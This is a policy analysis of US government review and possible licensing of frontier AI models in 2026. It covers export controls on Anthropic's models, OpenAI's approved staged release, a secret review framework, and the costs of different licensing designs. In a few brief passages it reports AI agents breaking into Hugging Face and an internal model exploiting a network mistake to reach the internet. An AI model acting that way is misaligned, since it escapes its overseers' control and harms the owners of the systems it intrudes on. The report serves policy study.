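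The government's concern had some basis, though. Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model, so a broad enough jailbreak would have given the public the hacking abilities that Anthropic itself had decided to restrict. Nobody had found a jailbreak that broad, but Anthropic expected someone eventually would.

Administration officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" and its unwillingness to address the government's concerns. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that chief executive Dario Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. The relationship was already bad; earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labeled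 Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

The government eased the controls in stages, starting on June 26, when it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, the more dangerous of the two models, presumably because a short list of known users is easier to track than the general public. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for security problems.

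Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the product users got back was slightly less useful.

Other developers may be most worried that Anthropic lost access to its market even though Fable had already been through government testing. This happened after three days of sales, over evidence that Anthropic considered trivial. By contrast, a company that wins approval for a drug can usually count on selling it unless new evidence of harm appears.

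### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, the day the government partly restored Mythos. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's abilities beforehand. It started with about 20 partners, saying the government had requested a small group. The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government approved access customer by customer.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman said the approval process also involved Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. He described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI dealt with them. Sol became available to the general public on July 9, after the administration approved a broad release, according to Quartz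 (2026).

The review of Sol went beyond the June order in two ways. Officials were interested in what Sol could do in biology, as well as in the hacking abilities the order concerns. The government also seems to have had the final say on the early users, although the order has the developer and the government choose them together. The voluntary framework that was supposed to govern such reviews did not yet exist.

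OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". Altman confirmed that the company was still discussing a possible government ownership stake. If the government bought a stake, it would be reviewing the products of a company it partly owned and those of that company's competitors.

### The framework nobody has published

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on August 3 that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

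Only the outline of the White House framework is public, because the executive order specified what it had to cover. The threshold for a covered model, the tests, the way officials choose trusted partners and the consequences of a bad result remain unknown. In August the White House previewed the framework for a select group of technology companies. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the White House generally left smaller and open-source companies out of these conversations.

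On September 9, 28 organizations asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework. They ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for less regulation. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepts that some parts may need to stay secret but warns that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench their models and lead to regulatory capture. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, takes up the same argument.

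Stern found that published FDA guidance sped up later device approvals, which gives some support to that argument. If only the largest AI companies know what reviewers want, newcomers don't get that benefit. A small developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, but it can't run the classified tests itself or budget for a standard it has never seen.

Open-weight developers also can't start with 20 customers and expand access later, as OpenAI did, so an official who is unsure about an open-weight model has more reason to object before release. However, no public case shows that the framework has delayed or stopped an open-weight release, so the harm described in the letter is still a prediction.

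Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense because developers could train their models to do well on published tests, and the tests might reveal weaknesses in real systems. Neither reason applies to the review's deadlines, its procedures or the names of its decision-makers.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in early September to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The White House had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News. It was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that were unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating developer may also share a model with foreign governments. There is no sign that the White House has published it since.

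### Congress and the September accord

Congress considered writing review into law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in mid-September. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws such as California's.

Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would give the government access to models 45 days before release. On September 29 he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Any senator can block a bill under this procedure, and Ted Cruz did, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The Senate never voted, so the outcome is little evidence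 of how much support the bill had.

On the same day, Trump published a voluntary accord with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Its four points mostly concern internal controls and independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the approach as self-regulation.

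The original text had no dates. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the year. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Such intrusions were already a concern because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer.

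The companies are to have minimum standards for the controls in place by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A company can release a model without its auditor's agreement, so the accord should not delay launches. It could still affect smaller companies later if large customers or government agencies begin to expect audits, because part of the cost of compliance is fixed regardless of a company's size. So far, only some of the world's richest companies have made the commitment.

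### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner calls the administration's approach a "de facto" licensing system. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained in June that the administration was "deciding company by company" who got the newest models, without any law or process. The White House denies this most clearly in the executive order's disclaimer. On June 26, it described its dealings with the labs as collaboration.

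Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different things. The order itself does not require a license. Unlike a company that sells an unapproved drug, a developer can ignore the review without breaking the law.

The events of June come close to licensing, even though no statute required OpenAI to apply for a license. OpenAI received its request two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market, so it had good reason to think that a refusal would bring a similar directive. A request works much like a license requirement if the official making it can shut the product down afterward.

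The system lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable for companies. It has no public standard or deadline, and the executive order states that it gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. Anthropic had asked for a more formal system, saying in a June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

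The companies got some of the benefits of approval. When Anthropic brought Fable back, it reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Altman said a company offering a powerful model widely has to be confident in its safety claims, or "the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". A respected reviewer can help provide that confidence, but its approval is harder for customers to interpret because the standard is secret.

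Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and had spent ten weeks advising officials on the approach in the June order, yet it received the harsher treatment. This contrasts with Carpenter's research on drugs, which suggests that reviewers act faster on companies they know well. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that when officials have this much discretion, a company's political relations may matter more than its record with technical reviewers.

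### Days of delay

The dates allow a rough measure of how long each model was unavailable:

| Model | Restriction | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Off for all users from June 12 to July 1 | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | Off from June 12; selected American organizations regained access from June 26 | 14 days for them, longer for others |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 approved customers from June 26; general release on July 9 | 13 days |

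These waits are short compared with those in other industries and with the usual Chinese review of a new model. A few weeks of lost sales is a small part of a subscription product's total revenue unless customers leave for good.

The 13 days for Sol may overstate or understate the government's effect. OpenAI said uncertainty about the model's risks was one of its own reasons for a phased release, so it might have begun with a limited group anyway. But officials saw the model's capabilities before June 26, and OpenAI has not said whether those talks had already delayed the announcement.

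Mythos users abroad waited longest to regain access. Quartz reported on July 9, 27 days after the shutdown, that only a narrow set of American organizations had the model. Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for the foreign partners with whom it had previously shared Mythos. This was the reverse of the drug lag, because American regulation made foreigners wait longer than Americans for an American product.

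It is unknown whether later models waited longer. OpenAI had released Astra by early September, but there seems to be no public record of when the government first received it or whether the review changed its release date. Since the framework is secret and taking part is voluntary, a company can delay a release for review without outsiders noticing.

### Customers, rivals and costs

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, which gives a rough idea of how many were affected, but no public figures show how many canceled or how much revenue the company lost. Those customers could still use Anthropic's older models, and many were probably willing to wait. Bove suggested that the risk of another shutdown could create uncertainty about Anthropic's plans to go public. That is a reasonable guess, but the $965 billion valuation Bove cites dates from May, so it can't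 show how investors reacted.

The approved customers, about 20 organizations, may have benefited from being able to build products with Sol for 13 days while their competitors could not. OpenAI did not name them at the time, so it is impossible to tell whether they were mostly large companies.

The better evidence on concentration comes from the resources that review requires. Before launching Fable, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards. After the controls ended, it promised to assign technical staff to government tests, set up teams to work on the government's priorities, and provide significant computing power. Anthropic can do this easily, but a start-up with one promising model and thirty engineers would have trouble doing even part of it.

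One company in a difficult position made these commitments, and the government has not said that it expects the same from others. No start-up is known to have given up on a frontier model because of the 2026 reviews, though computing costs had already kept most start-ups from developing one.

After June 12, foreign customers had reason to look for other suppliers, because the US government had shown that it could cut them off overnight. It could not do this to customers of Mistral, the leading French AI company, and a company running a downloaded Chinese open-weight model was even safer from a cutoff. The German encryption company Brokat and the French satellite maker Alcatel had similarly gained customers because of earlier American export rules.

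So far, this argument rests on incentives. No public contract or funding round for Mistral or a Chinese developer has been clearly linked to the June restrictions. A new investment in Mistral would not by itself show a link, because investors were funding AI companies almost everywhere. Better evidence would be foreign buyers who said they switched because of the directive, or usage figures showing that they left in June and did not return. Even those customers could have switched to another American company.

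The directive's effect on European policy is just as uncertain. European politicians wanted to depend less on American technology long before 2026, so it may have strengthened their case without changing what they did. No European law or budget decision can yet be traced to the directive. Conner's question about foreign governments could turn out to be more important. Britain's institute tested Fable before its release. If the secret framework restricts such early access, allied countries would have to rely on American reviewers or wait for the public version.

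### Research and staff

The directive affected Anthropic's own staff most directly, because employees who were foreign nationals could not legally use the company's newest models for 18 days, even at its San Francisco offices. At least one large American space company had stopped hiring foreigners in response to similar rules. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation and advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A year-long ban could well have led researchers to leave, but there is no evidence that anyone left over this one.

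Moving a laboratory abroad would not have helped Anthropic. The ban covered foreign nationals everywhere, so a London office would probably have had more staff who were barred from using the models. The rule gave researchers more reason to join or start a foreign company that trained its own models. RSA followed the same logic with its Australian encryption project in the 1990s.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have moved research out of the United States because of the 2026 restrictions. The only documented movement of staff was by OpenAI, from San Francisco to Washington.

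## Which past effects would recur under frontier AI licensing

The restrictions of 2026 lasted only weeks, so they are poor evidence of what a permanent licensing regime would do. Older technologies are a better guide, though frontier AI differs from them in important ways:

| | What needs permission | Review time against product life | Compliance cost against development cost | How easily the work moves | Use without approval |
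|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Human trials and sale | About 17 months after the 1990s reforms, against a decade or more of sales | High, because the required trials are among the largest costs | Trials move easily | Mostly in trials |
| Modified crops | Field trials, growing and import | More than 10 years for BASF's Amflora potato, against patents of about 20 years | About a quarter ($34 million of $136 million) | Laboratories move, but crops bred for local fields do not | Contained research |
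| High-risk devices | Trials and sale | 4.5 years from first contact to US approval, against 3 to 4 years before rivals arrive | About three-quarters ($75 million of roughly $96 million) | First launches move easily | Mostly in trials |
| Satellites | Export, including sharing designs | 106 days in 2006, against 2 to 3 years from order to launch | 1 to 8% of foreign sales | With difficulty | Yes, at home |
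| Frontier AI | Depends on the law | 30 to 45 days in recent US plans, against a few months before a better model | From under 0.01% to about 1% for a light review | Computing moves easily, teams less so | Yes, inside the lab |

The three-quarters figure is rough because the device costs come from two studies of different companies. A 45-day review would be very short for a drug, but OpenAI had a newer model out about two months after it released Sol to the public.

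### Compliance costs for large and small developers

The most detailed public estimate of compliance costs, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), covers the strictest draft of the EU's rules then under negotiation. It assumes that a developer assigns five extra people to testing for three to five months, pays outside evaluators and writes technical documents. Compliance costs about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10²⁶. The larger model requires 33 times the total investment, so compliance falls from 1.34 to 0.07 percent of that investment. The Future Society wanted stricter rules and so had a reason to make them look inexpensive, but it used San Francisco salaries, which are high and raise the estimate.

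Other estimates vary widely. CCIA (2024), a technology industry association, quotes an official estimate that a proposed American reporting rule would take 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each, which is about $67,000 at $200 an hour. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by up to 17 percent. AEI, an American think tank, calls compliance estimates of this kind "notoriously unreliable".

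Estimates of development costs depend on whether they count only the final training run or all research computing. By July 2026 the most expensive training run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg in *The price of the frontier*. But Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. The share was 12 percent at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and 23 percent at MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released.

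The table below therefore uses each company's annual spending on computing. The light regime costs $1.6 million a year, roughly The Future Society's figure for one of the largest models. The heavy regime is hypothetical and costs $50 million, enough to pay about 100 specialists at the highest Anthropic salary The Future Society found.

| Company | Annual computing spending | Light regime | Heavy regime |
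|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its rate in late 2026 | $40 billion | 0.004% | 0.13% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 0.03% | 1% |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | $216 million | 0.7% | 23% |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | $141 million | 1.1% | 35% |

Anthropic's figure, from Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, includes computing for customers, while the others cover only research. Even if Anthropic used only a quarter of its computing for research, the heavy regime would cost it about half a percent. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese, so an American law would reach them mainly through their American sales, but their stock market filings provide figures that are rarely available for developers of that size.

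All four companies could afford a light review. A heavy one would barely affect the leaders but could stop a company the size of MiniMax from competing. This gap is likely to widen. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites research that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. As the leaders' spending rises, a fixed fee matters less to them each year, but a newcomer still has to pay it in full from the start.

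### What a delay costs

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time. It defines length as the time the task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. Over a delay of d days, the frontier therefore grows by

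2^(d/110) − 1

which is 21 percent in 30 days, 33 percent in 45 and 76 percent in 90.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. A 10 percent error in either direction would put the 45-day figure between 29 and 37 percent.

The value of this growth is harder to estimate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the tasks the models could handle were 33 and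 41 times shorter than the extrapolations implied. Customers who wait 45 days for a new model may therefore miss less than the 33 percent growth suggests.

These percentages measure how far the frontier moves, and a company keeps advancing with it while its model is under review. If a lab finishes a new model every four months and each one waits 45 days for approval, the lab still releases three models a year, and each is its newest release for four months. Its customers get each model 45 days later, but its researchers lose no time.

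The financial loss is also small if every competitor waits equally long. A 45-day delay reduces a product's present value by 1.2 percent if the company's cost of capital is 10 percent, and by 2.2 percent if it is 20 percent. If the review in the worked example from the start of this report took 45 days, cost 1 instead of 20, and approved 95 percent of products, the large firm's project would be worth 52.9 and the small firm's 51.9. The small firm, which gave up under the two-year drug-style review, would do almost as well as the large one.

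A review delay hurts a company more when it has nothing else to sell. A start-up with MiniMax's research budget and no earlier product would spend $17 million on computing during a 45-day review, more than ten times the cost of light compliance. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its existing products would bring in about $8 billion during a review of the same length.

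### What ties frontier development to a place

An engineer in San Francisco can start a training run in Norway, so computing is easier to move than a drug trial, which needs local doctors and patients. Anthropic's draft stock market filing listed planned spending of $111 billion with Google Cloud, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Contracts like these probably tie a lab more closely to a supplier than to a country, since all three suppliers have data centers around the world. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company also plans its own data centers, which would be harder to leave.

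A lab can move its largest training runs only to places that already have enough AI chips, and American export law restricts sales of the best ones to China. Denain and Wu assumed that MiniMax and Z.ai trained on Nvidia's H800, which matches the peak speed of the standard H100 but has worse memory and slower connections between chips. A lab that left the United States to escape a licensing law would therefore be more likely to choose an allied country, and allies might adopt similar rules.

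Cheap power is a fairly weak reason for AI developers to move. A 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research group, found that energy made up only 2 to 6 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model, so halving the price of electricity would save at most 3 percent. Getting enough power quickly matters more, because a developer earns nothing from expensive chips while they sit idle without a grid connection.

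Epoch AI estimated that research staff account for 29 to 49 percent of development cost. The Future Society says salaries in San Francisco are usually two to three times those in the EU. On these figures, a lab that could move to the EU and pay local rates would save 15 to 33 percent of its development cost. The leading American labs have not moved their main teams to Europe, which suggests they get something valuable from staying. They may need particular researchers who would refuse to move, or who could demand American pay anywhere. A compliance cost of 1 percent is unlikely to make these labs leave when much larger savings have not.

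Capital can cross borders too, but a lab that already has plenty has little reason to move for more. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Hutcheson, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, also expects that money won't be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. A challenger has fewer choices, because investors may be reluctant to fund a team that has just moved away from its customers and potential recruits.

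A lab cannot move its customers, so a rule on sales applies to it wherever it trains its models. A rule that applied only to training would probably lead labs to move training runs abroad before many researchers relocated.

### Using a model before approval

While a drug company earns nothing from a drug awaiting approval, an AI lab can immediately use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments for the next one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly building their own successors. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research.

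In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR overestimated AI's contribution. Faster researchers need more computing to test their ideas, so a company that speeds up its researchers will also expand its computing. Counting the extra computing separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80 percent to less than half.

Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

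(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

This formula can be used to estimate how much progress a lab would lose if it couldn't use a new model internally during a review. If the model adds 20 percent to the lab's effective research labor, progress speeds up by 11 percent, and a 45-day ban on using it would set the lab back about four days. If the model doubles research labor, the ban would set the lab back about two weeks. Both labor increases are only illustrations, and the formula is a simplification.

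A review that covers only sales avoids this loss, so it gives labs little reason to move research. But it also leaves the most capable models unreviewed while they are in use. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that exploited a network mistake in September to get limited access to the internet. A review before sale could have come too late to prevent that.

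Lorica discusses two proposals to cover labs' internal use of models. One would require labs to evaluate a model before using it to help build its successor, and the other would require three to nine months of public use first. If labs elsewhere kept going during that wait, the length of tasks that frontier models can complete would grow 1.8- to 5.7-fold at METR's doubling time. Lorica also doubts that public use would reveal the risks of giving a model access to a lab's research tools.

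A long ban on internal use would probably push research abroad more strongly than any rule on sales. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that AI-driven improvement is the core of its business plan and that the company will lose to rivals without it. A lab that believes this might give up some American sales to keep using its best model, especially if its competitors could keep using theirs.

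### Models that nobody can recall

An agency can withdraw a drug or order a company to turn off a hosted AI model, but it can't recall open weights.

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of a flaw that would cause $10 million of harm a month, and testers would discover the flaw after one month. If the developer can shut the model down, the expected harm is $100,000. If the weights are open and people keep using them for two years, it is $2.4 million. A reviewer who accepts the same expected harm from both would need the chance of a flaw in the open model to be 24 times lower. This calculation leaves out the benefits of open release, such as letting outside researchers find the flaw sooner. It also assumes the harm continues for the full two years, though defenders might fix the threatened systems well before then.

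Even a reviewer with no wish to protect the large closed labs would probably approve open models more slowly than closed ones. Among the older technologies, the closest parallel is encryption software, which also spreads by copying. Foreign programmers could build strong encryption while American companies waited for export licenses. Foreign labs could likewise publish open weights that an American reviewer would have blocked.

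### Three designs and their likely effects

The forecasts below assume that the United States acts alone and that other countries keep their present rules.

| | Fixed 30 to 45 days before sale | License before training | Open-ended official discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading labs | Stay; some first launches abroad | Stay, but may train abroad | Stay; lose some foreign customers and recruits |
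| Challengers | Small added burden | Fewer reach the frontier | More sell themselves or avoid the frontier |
| Open-weight developers | Offer hosted models first; some refusals | Frontier releases largely end in the US | Hold back their strongest models |
| Foreign rivals | Gain a few weeks in other markets | Gain most in research | Gain cautious customers |

#### A fixed review before sale

A leading lab would probably keep its research at home under this design, since moving would not avoid the review. If the rule covered only American sales, the lab might launch in Britain or Japan first, as drug companies did after 1962. This would be easier for the lab than it was for drug companies, because it could offer its service abroad without a factory or a sales force. But a government worried about hacking would have little reason to let foreigners use a dangerous model first, so it would probably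 review foreign launches too.

Challengers would lose little relative to the leaders, since everyone would wait equally long. But even a six-week wait could force a start-up that is nearly out of cash to sell itself to a larger company. Concentration like that in the drug industry would become likely only if the required tests were expensive or reviews repeatedly ran past the deadline.

An open-weight developer could offer a hosted version after approval and publish the weights later. That would give reviewers some evidence from real use. It would also give competitors with closed models more time to win customers, and the developer would have to pay for computing that users of downloaded weights normally provide themselves.

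Foreign rivals would gain in markets where they do not have to wait. If an American lab is four months ahead of a Chinese one and licensing delays its launches everywhere by 45 days, the lead customers see shrinks to about two and a half months. The research lead stays at four months, unless the delay also reduces the sales or user feedback that help fund and improve the next model.

#### A license before training

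A lab that waited six months for a license could not train its final model during that time, while unlicensed rivals abroad continued. Its loss would therefore match the frontier's growth over those months, a 3.2-fold increase in the length of tasks that models can complete. The lab could still run experiments, which use most research computing. Extending the law to experiments would close that gap but greatly increase the number of projects that need permission.

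Leading labs would have a good reason to rent computing abroad for their largest training runs, much as drug companies moved first trials abroad and brought the successful drugs home. Congress could remove most of this incentive by banning sales in the United States of any model trained without a license. It could also require American companies to get a license wherever they train, although that would encourage founders to set up new companies elsewhere.

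Requiring a licence before training would probably concentrate development more than other licensing designs would. Officials would have no model to test, so they would have to judge the applicant's plans, security and past conduct. Carpenter's research suggests that the agency would review a newcomer more slowly because the newcomer has no record with it, and the newcomer would have no finished model to show investors while it waited.

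The effect on open-weight developers would depend largely on the license conditions. A requirement to protect weights from theft would make little sense for a company planning to publish them, so the agency would probably have to forbid publication or write separate rules. As with the 2023 proposals, the United States could lose this part of the industry to China even if no lab relocated.

Licensing training still has the strongest safety case of the three, because regulators can act before there is a dangerous model to steal or misuse.

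#### Open-ended official discretion

The events of June 2026 were brief, but a permanent system of that kind would make sudden shutdowns a continuing risk. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $183 million a day, a 19-day halt to all sales would cost $3.5 billion. Its actual loss in June must have been far smaller, because its older models stayed available and its revenue was lower then. A start-up with only one model would have no older models to sell during a shutdown.

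The leading labs could afford staff in Washington and would get better access to officials, which would help them against challengers. But officials with this much discretion can also punish a leading lab they dislike, as Anthropic's experience suggests. Discretion would therefore help large companies as a group more reliably than any one of them. Political favor might even shift market share among the leading labs.

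Foreign customers would have a lasting reason to keep a second supplier, even if American models were better. Restrictions based on nationality would also discourage foreign researchers from joining American labs. Of the three designs, only discretion would allow such restrictions to be introduced suddenly. Over several years, this could move more research than a known 45-day wait would, though a company that expects its own government to be just as unpredictable would gain little by leaving.

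American developers of open models would find it hardest to plan. An official worried about being blamed for an irreversible release could delay an answer, and without a deadline the developer would have nothing to appeal. Investors may choose closed models instead, even before any such delay occurs.

### Remedies and their costs to safety

Exempting models below a capability threshold would protect most small developers. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) argues that abilities indicate risk better than training computation does, since an efficient model can be more dangerous than a larger one. But officials can measure a model's abilities only after training has produced something to test. A license required before training would therefore need a threshold based on training computation, cost or a forecast of the model's abilities.

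Thresholds also go out of date quickly. California's law requires a state department to recommend updates every year, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). METR's doubling time implies a tenfold increase in task length over that year. New York lets regulators write rules directly, which should be faster, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) explains.

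A small company exempt from review may build a dangerous model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. A company that learns from the leaders this way may approach their abilities at a fraction of their cost. An exemption based on revenue, like part of California's, is therefore good for competition but a poor indicator of how dangerous a company's models are. Testing every model briefly and reserving full review for those that show dangerous abilities would be safer than such an exemption, although small developers would still have to pay for the brief test.

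A review deadline would help challengers the most, since they would know how much cash they need. If applications are approved automatically when the agency misses the deadline, as they were for American drugs before 1962, an overworked agency could allow the release of a dangerous model without finishing its review. Automatic refusal would avoid this, but the deadline would then help the company much less. A reasonable compromise is to allow the agency one extension for a stated reason, after which a named official must decide. Even then, some risks may take longer than 45 days to find, and experience with FDA deadlines suggests that reviewers under time pressure approve some products they should have examined further.

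Having reviewers work alongside the lab's own testers would also save time, but the model would still be unfinished, so the developer would have to show that later changes had not made it more dangerous.

Published criteria would probably speed up reviews, as Stern found for devices, and would help newcomers most. But developers might train models specifically to pass the tests, and a published list of dangers may omit new ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favors required transparency over detailed rules, partly because AI changes faster than such rules can. An agency could publish the abilities it tests for and the level of risk it accepts, keep the test questions secret, and reserve the power to act on unlisted dangers. That power would bring back some uncertainty, so the agency should probably have to explain each use of it in writing and allow a quick appeal.

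Hiring more reviewers would shorten delays while reducing safety the least. Hiring 100 specialists would cost $50 million, about an eighth of a percent of Anthropic's annual computing spending. Charging companies in proportion to revenue would keep fees low for smaller challengers. But money might not be enough, because Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire people who understand these systems. Private testing firms could help, but Lorica points out that credit rating agencies gave good ratings to bad mortgage securities while being paid by the banks that issued them. Assigning testers at random and paying them from a common fund would reduce this conflict of interest.

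A well-staffed agency would also hold a lot of sensitive material. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding model details and information about cyber threats could attract attackers. Reviewers could test models on the lab's computers instead, though that would give the lab more control over what they see.

Mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's approval, would spare companies repeated reviews like those under Europe's 2001 Clinical Trials Directive. It would also give companies less reason to launch abroad first, because one approval would open several markets. Small companies would gain most, since they can least afford a separate team for each regulator.

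But recognition removes a second chance to catch mistakes. If two agencies each miss a danger 20 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both miss it only 4 percent of the time. With recognition, only one agency reviews the model, so the danger is missed 20 percent of the time. Agencies that use similar tests would often make the same mistakes, so losing the second review would matter less than these figures suggest. Companies might also apply to the most lenient member, as device makers could with Europe's notified bodies. Countries could limit these risks by recognizing only agencies that pass regular audits and by keeping the power to suspend a model at home, but they would have to share some of their classified tests to know whether another agency's review was good enough.
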